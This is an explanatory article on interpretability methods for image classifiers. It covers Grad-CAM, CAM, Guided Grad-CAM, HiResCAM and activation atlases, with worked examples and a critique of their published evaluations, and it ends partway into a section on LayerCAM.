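# Grad-CAM and activation atlases: explaining what drives an image classifier's decisions

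## Scores, feature maps and gradients in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels that people gave to a large collection of example pictures. The standard version of ImageNet, the best-known such collection, has 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes. A classifier can be very accurate without it being clear why it gave a picture a particular label. Grad-CAM and the activation atlas are two tools for finding the reasons. Grad-CAM (short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) marks the regions of one picture that support one class. An activation atlas is a map of the visual features that one layer of a network represents across many pictures.

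*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduces its method with a photograph of a cat and a dog. ImageNet has a class that fits each animal, "tiger cat" and "boxer". If a network labels the photograph "tiger cat", the label doesn't show whether the network relied on the stripes, the ears, or something in the background that often appeared next to cats in the training pictures. It also doesn't show why "boxer" scored lower when the dog is also clearly visible.

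### From pixels to a score

Both tools were first developed for convolutional networks. The input to such a network is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. The first layer slides a set of small filters over that grid. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, and a function called ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. The outputs of each filter form a new grid, which is one channel of the layer. The next layer takes all of these grids as input and applies its own filters in the same way. Pooling steps shrink the grids along the way, so a single position deep in the network depends on a large patch of the original picture.

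A feature map is the grid of values that one channel produces. In VGG, a widely used convolutional network, the feature maps of the last convolutional layer measure 14 × 14. If the layer has 512 channels, a common number, it represents a photograph as a block of 14 × 14 × 512 numbers, about 100,000 in all. Each feature map in this block shows how strongly one filter responded at each of 196 places. The same numbers can also be grouped by place, and the 512 values at one place form an activation vector. *Grad-CAM* adds up feature maps, while *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), the paper that introduced the atlas, collects activation vectors.

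The last layers of the network combine the whole block into one number per class, called the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the network's prediction. In many networks these layers are fully connected, meaning that every output depends on every input with its own weight, and their outputs are no longer arranged in a grid. Finding *where* the evidence was therefore requires going back at least as far as the last convolutional layer.

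A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Explanations usually use the logits instead, because a class's probability can go up just because the other classes' logits went down. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this reason for using logits to synthesise pictures that score highly for a chosen class. For example, if the logits are 8 for "tiger cat" and 7 for "boxer", and we ignore the other 998 classes, the probability of "tiger cat" is 73%. If blurring the dog lowers the "boxer" logit to 4 and leaves the "tiger cat" logit unchanged, the probability of "tiger cat" rises to 98%. An explanation of the probability would therefore have to include the dog's pixels, which may be appropriate when asking why the network chose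 cat rather than dog, but not when asking what in the picture looks like a cat to the network.

### What the gradient measures

If the logit were simply a weighted sum of the pixel values, the weights would tell the whole story. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum. Close to any one picture, though, it behaves like one, for the same reason that a short enough stretch of a curve looks straight. Write $S_c(I)$ for the logit of class $c$ on an image $I$, and $I_0$ for the photograph of the cat and the dog. For an image that differs only slightly from the photograph,

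$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + \sum_i w_i\,(I_i - I_{0,i}), \qquad w_i = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_i}\right|_{I_0}$$

The sum runs over every colour value of every pixel. Each $w_i$ is a derivative, the rate at which the logit rises as value $i$ increases and everything else stays fixed. If $w_i$ is 0.5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005. If $w_i$ is negative, raising the value slightly lowers the logit. Together, these derivatives form the gradient.

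Backpropagation computes the derivative of the logit with respect to every input value in a single backward pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer. Estimating the gradient by changing one value at a time would mean rerunning the network for each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image. Training also uses backpropagation, so every deep learning library already has it, which is much of why gradient-based explanations became popular. The backward pass can also stop at a convolutional layer, where it gives the derivative of the logit with respect to every entry of the feature maps. Grad-CAM starts from those derivatives.

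For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the derivatives of a class's logit with respect to the three colour values, kept the largest absolute value, and drew the results as an image. An attribution is a number that measures how much a pixel, location, channel or activation vector contributed to a logit, according to a stated rule. A heatmap shows the attribution for every location, laid over the picture. The heatmap of Simonyan and colleagues is a gradient map, which many papers call a saliency map, and is one of the simplest forms of attribution. It needs no labels beyond those used to train the classifier, and takes one backward pass per class.

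Simonyan and colleagues interpreted a bright pixel on a gradient map as one that needs to change very little to move the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. The first claim follows from the definition of a gradient, but the second doesn't, since the definition doesn't refer to objects. Dropping the signs also makes evidence for a class look the same as evidence against it, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A bright patch on the dog could mean that brightening those pixels would raise the "tiger cat" logit or lower it.

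### Sensitivity, contribution and saturation

A deeper problem is that sensitivity differs from contribution. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the total and the second only 10,000, which reverses the ranking. Explaining why the total is 115,000 dollars requires the contributions, because the derivatives alone are misleading.

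Multiplying each derivative by its input value gives each input's exact contribution to a linear model's score. This can fail completely for a neural network, because the network's output can stop changing as an input changes. The derivative is then zero, and so is the product, even if the input contributed to the score.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the smallest possible example, a network with one input:

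$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$$

Below $x = 1$ the output equals $x$, so the slope is 1. Above that the output stays at 1, so the slope is 0. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, compared with 0 at $x = 0$. Since there is only one input, it is responsible for the entire difference. Yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, and so is the gradient times the input. This flattening of the output around the input is called saturation. Using logits instead of probabilities removes the flattening that softmax causes, but units inside the network can still saturate.

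Removing parts of the input and observing the output does not always help either. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an example with two inputs, in which the output rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, both derivatives are zero. Removing either input alone does not change the output, because the other is enough, but removing both reduces it to zero. Similarly, if either the stripes or the pointed ears were enough to classify the cat photograph, covering them one at a time would make both seem unimportant.

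The solution is to compare the input with a reference input, usually called a baseline, instead of only with nearby inputs. Integrated Gradients, by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the difference between the two. In the one-input example, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2. The average slope is 1/2 and the difference is 2, so the attribution is 1, which correctly matches the change in the output.

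Integrated Gradients requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline changes the result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Measured from (0, 0), Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly. Measured from (1, 0), it gives all the credit to $x_2$, because $x_1$ never changed. Neither result is an error. For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. A pixel that equals its baseline value gets no credit, so the black pixels of a black cat get none, however much their darkness mattered to the classifier. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

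### One decision or the whole model

Everything so far concerns one picture and one class. A heatmap for the cat photograph might show that the evidence lay on the animal's flank. It would not show whether the network has a general detector for stripes, whether it uses the same detector for zebras, or what else it has learned to detect that this photograph does not contain. By contrast, Selvaraju and colleagues note, pictures synthesised to activate some part of a network describe the model overall and are not specific to any one input.

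Explaining a classifier's decisions involves at least three separate questions: where in an image the evidence for a class such as "tiger cat" lies, which features the network has, and which classes those features support. Grad-CAM and its relatives address the first by producing a coarse heatmap from feature maps and gradients. An activation atlas addresses the second by taking activation vectors from a million images, averaging similar ones, and showing each average as a synthetic picture. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares looking at single images to inspecting trees one at a time when the aim is a map of the forest. The atlas omits any feature that none of the sampled images activates. The pictures alone also don't show how features affect the classifier's decisions, so the paper labels each region with the classes it tends to support. It computes those labels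 from gradients of the logits, so the earlier warnings about gradients apply to them too.

(Readers who go to the papers should beware of the words "local" and "global". In *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on attribution, a local method explains one prediction and a global method explains the model. Ancona and colleagues use "local" for sensitivity and "global" for contribution, both of them for a single picture, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) follows them.)

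An explanation from either tool is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used, but neither tool can be used to check the faithfulness of its own explanations. If the heatmap for "tiger cat" highlights the sofa, either the network relies on sofas or the heatmap is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues found it hard to tell errors of the model from errors of the attribution method by experiment, so they argued from axioms instead. Judging a heatmap by whether it makes sense is unreliable because, as Ancona and colleagues argue, people favour maps that match their expectations. A heatmap that falls on the cat has good localisation accuracy, meaning that it marks the object a person would mark, but it is unfaithful if the network was using the sofa. Distinguishing faithfulness from localisation accuracy requires tests that intervene on the model or the picture.

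### Shortcuts, adversarial inputs and vision transformers

The sofa is an example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows at the beach. It also describes a pneumonia detector that could identify the hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was at that hospital. Ordinary testing misses these shortcuts if the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, because the grass and the token are in them too. This is a major reason to examine what happens inside a classifier.

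Unlike a shortcut of this kind, which nobody plants, an adversarial input is an image that someone has altered on purpose to change the model's prediction, its explanation or both. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses a narrower definition that covers only predictions: samples whose classification an attacker can change to a class of the attacker's choice, often with a minimal alteration. The alteration may be too faint for a person to notice, or it may be an adversarial patch, which confines the change to one visible region, like a sticker. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the same gradient that goes into a gradient map. The gradient's signs show which way to change each pixel to raise or lower a logit.

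A vision transformer is an image model that doesn't use convolution. The model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token, that also encodes the patch's position. With patches of 16 pixels on a side, a picture 224 pixels on a side gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every token using information from all the others. One extra token, which belongs to no patch, collects the information used for classification, and the model computes the logits from that token alone. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, report that transformers have increasingly replaced convolutional networks for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids of the two.

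A convolutional filter combines only neighbouring positions, so each value in a feature map stays tied to one part of the picture, though that part may be large. In a vision transformer, a token starts as a description of its own patch, but from the first self-attention layer onwards it can carry information from anywhere in the picture. The tokens still form a 14 × 14 grid that can be drawn as a heatmap, but the value at each position may no longer describe that part of the picture.

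## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM extends an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM is very simple, but it works only on networks whose final layers have a particular structure. Most of Grad-CAM's steps can be understood as attempts to get the same result on networks without that structure.

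### Class activation mapping

CAM needs a network whose last convolutional layer feeds into just two operations. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average, so that a block of 14 × 14 × 512 numbers shrinks to 512. A single linear layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of those averages. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of locations, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out any constant term, the logit is

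$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \left(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Both sides of the equation add up the same numbers in a different order. The bracket on the right holds one number for each location. CAM draws these numbers as a heatmap, and their average is the logit. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes such a network as a classifier of small patches that scores the patch behind each location separately and averages the scores to get the logit for the whole picture. In one of Zhou and colleagues' photographs, the heatmap for "dome" covers the round upper part of a building and the heatmap for "palace" covers the flat part below.

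This calculation gives the exact contribution of each activation vector. It doesn't identify which pixels shaped that vector, because the activation at a location deep in the network depends on a large part of the image.

However, many networks don't end this way. VGG and AlexNet, an earlier convolutional network, both have several fully connected layers. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, followed by pooling and a linear layer, and trained the modified networks further on ImageNet. They also removed some pooling or convolutional layers, because a finer final grid gave better localisation. The share of pictures for which the top class was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG. For AlexNet it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

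The heatmap describes the rebuilt network, so someone who wants to know why the original VGG labelled a photograph "tiger cat" learns about a different model. For explanation, this is a worse problem than losing a couple of points of accuracy, which might be acceptable.

### The steps of Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM keeps the weighted sum of feature maps but takes the weights from gradients, which can be computed for any ordinary convolutional classifier without rebuilding it. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) review 57 papers on this family of heatmaps and find that most differ in how they estimate the weights, which layer they use and how they evaluate the result. Grad-CAM is still a standard topic in textbooks such as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

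The user first chooses a class, which can differ from the one the network predicted. For example, the user can request a heatmap for "boxer" on a photograph that the network labelled "tiger cat". Grad-CAM starts from the chosen class's logit, but it also works for any other differentiable output. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a model that answers questions about pictures, and asked what colour a fire hydrant was. The heatmap for the answer "red" covers the red lower part of the hydrant, and the one for "yellow" covers its yellow cap.

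The user also chooses a convolutional layer, normally the last one. Later layers respond to more meaningful features, such as parts of objects, and the last convolutional layer is the latest one that still has a grid. On VGG, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the heatmaps for "tiger cat" got steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers. On a 200-layer ResNet (a network with connections that skip over layers), heatmaps from the last set of layers found both the cat and the dog, but those from earlier sets with finer grids did not. Two people can therefore get different heatmaps from the same picture and network if they choose different layers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which gives recommendations for models that analyze microscope images of tissue, asks researchers to report the layer they chose.

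Next, in the backward pass, the program sets the gradient at the output to 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other class, then backpropagates to the chosen layer. This gives one derivative for every entry of every feature map.

Grad-CAM then averages the derivatives within each feature map, which leaves one weight per channel:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

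The weight is meant to measure how much the class depends on a feature, regardless of where the feature occurs in the picture, which the feature map already records. In effect, the weights treat everything after the chosen layer as one linear layer, which CAM had to build into the network. Averaging also evens out noise in the derivatives. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest this as the reason to prefer it to taking the largest derivative, although the errors in their localisation test were nearly the same (59.65% against 59.96%).

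The weights can be informative by themselves. In a network trained to recognise scenes, the same researchers found the channels with the highest and lowest weights for "bookstore" and used another group's method to name what each one detects. The channels with the highest weights included detectors for books and shelves, and those with the lowest included detectors for sky, road, water and cars.

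The remaining steps combine the feature maps and remove negative values:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

A channel adds nothing at a location if its activation there is zero or its weight for the class is zero. If the total across channels is negative, the features at that location count against the class on balance. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero because they want to show only support for the class, and because those locations probably belong to other objects in the picture.

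The heatmap is as coarse as the feature maps. To lay it over a photograph 224 pixels on a side, the program enlarges the 14 × 14 grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends between neighbouring values. Each value covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels. This blending produces the soft, rounded blobs in published Grad-CAM heatmaps, so their outlines shouldn't be read as outlines that the network detected.

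All of this takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

### A case small enough to do by hand

Take a network with just two feature maps, each 2 × 2, followed by average pooling and a linear layer with weights 2 and −2 for the class we care about:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The averages are 1 and 1.5, so the logit is 2 × 1 − 2 × 1.5 = −1. Raising any entry of the first feature map by 1 raises its average by 0.25 and the logit by 0.5. The derivative is therefore 0.5 at all four locations, and so is the average, which gives a channel weight of 0.5. By the same reasoning the other channel gets −0.5. The weighted sum, before and after the removal of negative values, is

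$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.5\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -3 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

CAM uses the weights 2 and −2 directly and gets 8 at the top left and −12 at the bottom right. Each result is the Grad-CAM value before ReLU multiplied by four, the number of locations.

This holds for every network with such an ending. If the logit is $\sum_k w^c_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$, then its derivative with respect to any single entry $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^c_k / Z$. That doesn't depend on the location, so averaging changes nothing:

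$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{w^c_k}{Z} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

The Grad-CAM sum is the CAM heatmap divided by $Z$. Programs rescale heatmaps before displaying them, which removes this constant, so the two methods then differ only in that Grad-CAM drops the negative values. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum instead of an average, which leaves no constant to remove.) *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) uses a still simpler network, in which each class has its own group of feature maps that all count equally. The Grad-CAM heatmap for a class is then the average of its group, so the forward pass produces the heatmaps for all the classes without computing gradients.

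Selvaraju and colleagues correctly describe Grad-CAM as a strict generalisation of CAM, but this doesn't mean its values can be interpreted the same way in every network. With a linear ending, the Grad-CAM values before ReLU add up to the logit (here 2 − 3 = −1), so each value is that location's contribution. With fully connected layers between the feature maps and the logit, the derivatives generally vary across locations and pictures. The formula still produces a heatmap, but the proof no longer applies, and the values need not add up to anything in particular.

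A Grad-CAM heatmap can be vivid even when the network gives the class a low score. In the tiny example, the logit is −1, so the evidence is against the class overall, but the rescaled heatmap still has a spot at full brightness in the top left corner.

Leaving out ReLU raised the localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98% in one test by Selvaraju and colleagues. The likely cause is rescaling. Their boxes enclose values above 15% of the maximum, so without rescaling, negative values would be excluded anyway. But if the program rescales the range from −3 to 2 onto 0 to 1, the two empty corners go from 0 to 0.6, well above the cut-off, and the box expands to include them.

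### Guided Grad-CAM and the counterfactual version

A coarse heatmap can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lay on the cat, but not whether the stripes or the ears mattered. Guided Grad-CAM tries to add this detail with a second method, Guided Backpropagation, which produces a gradient map by setting negative gradients to zero at each ReLU in the backward pass. The map therefore emphasises pixels that excite the network's detectors over pixels that suppress them. These maps are sharp, but they are nearly the same for the cat and the dog.

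Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the Grad-CAM heatmap to the size of the photograph and multiply it pixel by pixel with the Guided Backpropagation map. A pixel stays bright only if it is bright in both maps. For "tiger cat", the product shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes, and the dog disappears. They also tried Deconvolution, which alters the backward pass in a related way, and got similar pictures with more artefacts.

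If the detailed map hardly changes from class to class, then almost everything specific to "tiger cat" in the product comes from the 14 × 14 heatmap. The stripes are visible because they are sharp features inside the region the heatmap highlights, so seeing them is weaker evidence than it seems that the network used them to tell a tiger cat from other cats.

The counterfactual version looks for the parts of a picture that hold a class back. It reverses the sign of every derivative before averaging, and otherwise follows the same steps. In the small example the channel weights become −0.5 and 0.5, the weighted sum becomes −2 at top left and 3 at bottom right, and the heatmap is 3 at bottom right only. Removing the feature there would raise the logit from −1 to 2, a gain of exactly 3. (The match is exact because the ending is linear.)

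Negating the derivatives negates the whole weighted sum, so the counterfactual heatmap consists of the negative values that ordinary Grad-CAM discards in its ReLU step, with their signs flipped. The weighted sum before ReLU therefore contains both heatmaps.

### The original evaluations, 2016–2019

Across the 2016 and 2019 versions of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues describe user studies and a doctor-or-nurse classifier with a gender bias, and they claim that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. They also report the measurements below, most of which are of localisation accuracy.

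Grad-CAM's main competitor was c-MWP (contrastive marginal winning probability), introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016). It starts with a probability of 1 at the chosen class and passes it down through the network along connections with positive weights, giving larger shares to neurons that are more active and more strongly connected. The contrastive step repeats this for an artificial class such as "not elephant" and subtracts the result from the map for "elephant", which cancels whatever the two maps have in common.

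In one ImageNet test, the network has to name the right class and the method has to draw a box around the object. *Region-CAM* (2025) gives the usual rule that the overlap between the drawn box and the true box must be at least half of the area they cover together. That paper still uses the test, with the 16-layer VGG-16 as a network and Grad-CAM as a baseline. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of the heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. Their networks had never been trained on boxes.

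The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last follows from them by division.

| Method, on VGG-16 | Wrong class | Wrong class or wrong box | Right box, among pictures with the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 30.38% | 61.12% | 56% |
| c-MWP | 30.38% | 70.92% | 42% |
| Grad-CAM | 30.38% | 56.51% | 62% |
| CAM (rebuilt network) | 33.40% | 57.20% | 64% |

Grad-CAM has the lowest error, 0.7 points below CAM's. But the CAM network's classification error is 3 points higher, and a misclassified picture counts as a failure however good its heatmap is. Among the pictures that each network classified correctly, CAM drew the right box slightly more often. CAM also did better when each method had five guesses at the class, with an error of 45.14% against 46.41%. The result therefore supports the claim that Grad-CAM avoids damaging the classifier, but not a claim that its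 heatmaps fit objects better. On GoogLeNet, which already has a linear ending, both methods have an error of 60.09%, as the proof would suggest. Zhou and colleagues had already published that exact figure for CAM with a cut-off of 20% instead of 15%, so the tie may well have been inferred from the proof rather than newly measured.

Choe and colleagues object that the test mixes classification with localisation and uses a fixed cut-off even though the best cut-off varies. When they gave every method the right class, its own best cut-off and the same amount of data for tuning, five newer methods with large reported gains were not much better than CAM.

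The ranking of methods can reverse. Zhang and colleagues ran a box test on GoogLeNet, with the right class given and the cut-off tuned for each method. Plain gradient maps had an error of 41.6% and CAM had 48.1%. Their c-MWP had an error of 57.0%, because it tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so beating c-MWP at drawing boxes was not much of an achievement. The version without subtraction had the lowest error of those they ran, at 38.7%. The layers after the feature maps also affect the results. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) added a second output branch to the classifier, which improved Grad-CAM's localisation by 7.64 points on VGG-16 but worsened it by 0.80 points on a ResNet.

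The test can also give a better score to a worse heatmap. Taking the absolute value of each derivative, which confuses evidence for a class with evidence against it, lowered Grad-CAM's error from 59.65% to 58.19%. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the test hardly checks whether a heatmap distinguishes between classes. Choe and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that a patch of water may be better evidence for "duck" than a patch showing a foot, because photographs of ducks contain a lot of water and not much of the ducks' feet. A heatmap that shows this evidence correctly will mark the water and miss the feet, and will score worse as a result.

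Segmentation means assigning every pixel to a class. In *Seed, Expand and Constrain*, Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) trained a network to do this without hand-drawn outlines, using the brightest parts of CAM heatmaps as starting points, or seeds. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the CAM heatmaps with Grad-CAM heatmaps from a standard VGG-16. They report an overlap score of 49.6 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object, compared with 44.6 for CAM.

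I would not lean on that gap.

With CAM seeds, Kolesnikov and Lampert reported 50.7 on the validation pictures and 51.7 on the test pictures, both higher than the Grad-CAM result. The experiment does show that Grad-CAM seeds come close without the changes that CAM needed, since Kolesnikov and Lampert had to replace two of VGG's fully connected layers, remove two pooling layers and retrain. Selvaraju and colleagues also show two failures. In a picture of two people, only the faces were segmented, probably because faces are the most distinctive part of a person. In another picture, thin bicycles were missed, probably because a 14 × 14 grid is too coarse for them.

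Zhang and colleagues devised the pointing game to avoid using boxes. A method is given the name of an object in the picture, and scores a hit if the brightest point of its heatmap is on, or within 15 pixels of, an object of that kind. Selvaraju and colleagues modified the test by making heatmaps for the network's top five classes, some of which were not in the picture, and letting a method reject a class if its heatmap's maximum was below a threshold. A correct rejection counted as a hit. In this version, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%.

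Grad-CAM probably beat c-MWP because the rules changed. Under the original rules, using GoogLeNet on the COCO dataset of everyday scenes, c-MWP scored 53.8% and CAM 41.6%. Grad-CAM on the last layer of that network has its brightest point in the same place as CAM, so it should also have scored about 41.6%. The main text of the Grad-CAM paper says the modified game used the same GoogLeNet, although the appendix to the 2019 version names VGG-16. If the main text is right, Grad-CAM won because it was better at recognising absent classes, even though c-MWP was better at pointing to present ones.

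Only the comparison with occlusion maps was meant to measure faithfulness. An occlusion map is made by covering one region of a picture at a time and recording how much the class's score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues compared each method's ranking of the parts of a picture with the ranking from occlusion, using 2,510 pictures from PASCAL VOC 2007. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

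| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |

Grad-CAM scores higher than the older methods, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and the two rankings must have differed a great deal on most pictures. Agreement was much better for the model that answers questions about pictures, at 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for Guided Backpropagation. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, because it undervalues cues that can substitute for each other, like the stripes and the ears. A heatmap that correctly marks both therefore gets a lower score.

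## What averaging the gradients loses, and the methods that avoid it

Grad-CAM's averaging step loses no information when the derivatives are the same at every location, as they are when the feature maps feed into global average pooling and then a linear layer. When the derivatives differ between locations, Grad-CAM can highlight a location that lowered the score.

Suppose a layer has a single 2 × 2 feature map $A$, the derivatives of the logit are $G$, and the model is linear from this layer on:

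$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In a linear model, each location contributes its activation times its derivative. That makes 12 at the top left and −4 at the bottom right, so the logit is 8, leaving out any constant. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives first, which gives (3 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and then multiplies the whole feature map by that number:

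$$0.5\,A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two corners come out equally bright, although the feature at the bottom right lowers the class's logit. Removing it would raise the logit from 8 to 12. The ReLU doesn't correct this, because both values are already positive when Grad-CAM applies it.

A network can easily learn weights like these, because a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every location in every feature map. A detector for blue could support "airliner" at the top of a picture, where blue is probably sky, and count against it at the bottom, where blue is probably water. As Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, the single weight that Grad-CAM gives each feature map can scale the map or flip all of its signs, but it can't change the pattern.

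### Multiplying at each location

HiResCAM, the replacement that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own derivative and then adds up the channels:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}\right)$$

In the example this gives 12 and −4, and ReLU leaves only the top left corner. HiResCAM (High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping) needs one forward and one backward pass, the same as Grad-CAM. Despite the name, its grid is just as coarse.

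Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, when applied to the last convolutional layer. The logit of such a network is a weighted sum of all the entries in the feature maps, plus a constant, so its derivative with respect to each entry is that entry's weight. The HiResCAM value at a location, before ReLU, is therefore that location's contribution to the sum.

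HiResCAM is both guaranteed to be exact and different from Grad-CAM only in networks that feed their last feature maps straight into one fully connected layer without pooling. Draelos and Carin had to build variants of a ResNet and a DenseNet with that ending for their experiments. Standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets (another family of convolutional networks) pool before their linear layer, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all produce the same heatmap at the last convolutional layer, and it is exact. Neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to be exact for VGG and AlexNet, which have several fully connected layers, or for earlier layers of any of these networks.

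They used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 to measure how far each heatmap on those two networks was from the true contributions. HiResCAM's distance is zero by construction, so the experiment doesn't test it. Grad-CAM's error on the ResNet variant varied a lot by class, from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes.

Grad-CAM nevertheless covered the objects slightly better. On the ResNet variant, its average overlap with hand-drawn outlines was 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin also showed 250 pairs of heatmaps to online workers, who for most classes judged the Grad-CAM heatmap bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM. The HiResCAM heatmap is known to be correct for these networks, so anyone who chose a method by looking at heatmaps would have chosen the wrong one.

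For two lung abnormalities on chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmaps might have rejected the model because it seemed to rely on the wrong parts of the scan.

### Is averaging ever useful?

In *CAMERAS*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) argue that averaging is useful because individual derivatives are so sensitive that a small change in an activation can produce an exaggerated change in its weight. In their view, using the derivatives one by one makes heatmaps worse, while Grad-CAM's average suppresses the noise but loses detail. Their method instead enlarges the picture in several steps, to about 1,000 pixels on a side, and averages the activations and the derivatives over the versions that keep the same predicted class. It then multiplies the two averages location by location.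 They report up to 27.5% less error in the pointing game.

The objection doesn't apply where HiResCAM's guarantee holds, because the derivatives there are the weights of the last layer. Those weights are the same for every picture, so there is no noise to remove. When several nonlinear layers follow the feature maps, the derivatives change from picture to picture, and the choice is between a noisy estimate for each location and a steadier one that can have the wrong sign.

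Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, makes the trade-off more precise with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. Each player gets the average amount they add to the result, over all the orders in which the players could join. If the players are the grid locations and the result is the logit, exact calculation is infeasible, because even a 7 × 7 grid has 2<sup>49</sup> subsets of locations. But if a linear approximation replaces the network, each location adds its activations times their derivatives, whatever the order. HiResCAM before ReLU is therefore the Shapley value of the approximated network.

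That is only as good as the approximation. In the earlier example, the sum of two inputs stops mattering once it reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, the true Shapley values are 1/2 each, but both derivatives are zero, and so are the HiResCAM values. Cai's ShapleyCAM adds second derivatives to capture some of the curvature, but they are also zero here, so it would not help.

### LayerCAM and earlier layers

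LayerCAM also works location by location, but it sets negative derivatives to zero before multiplying:

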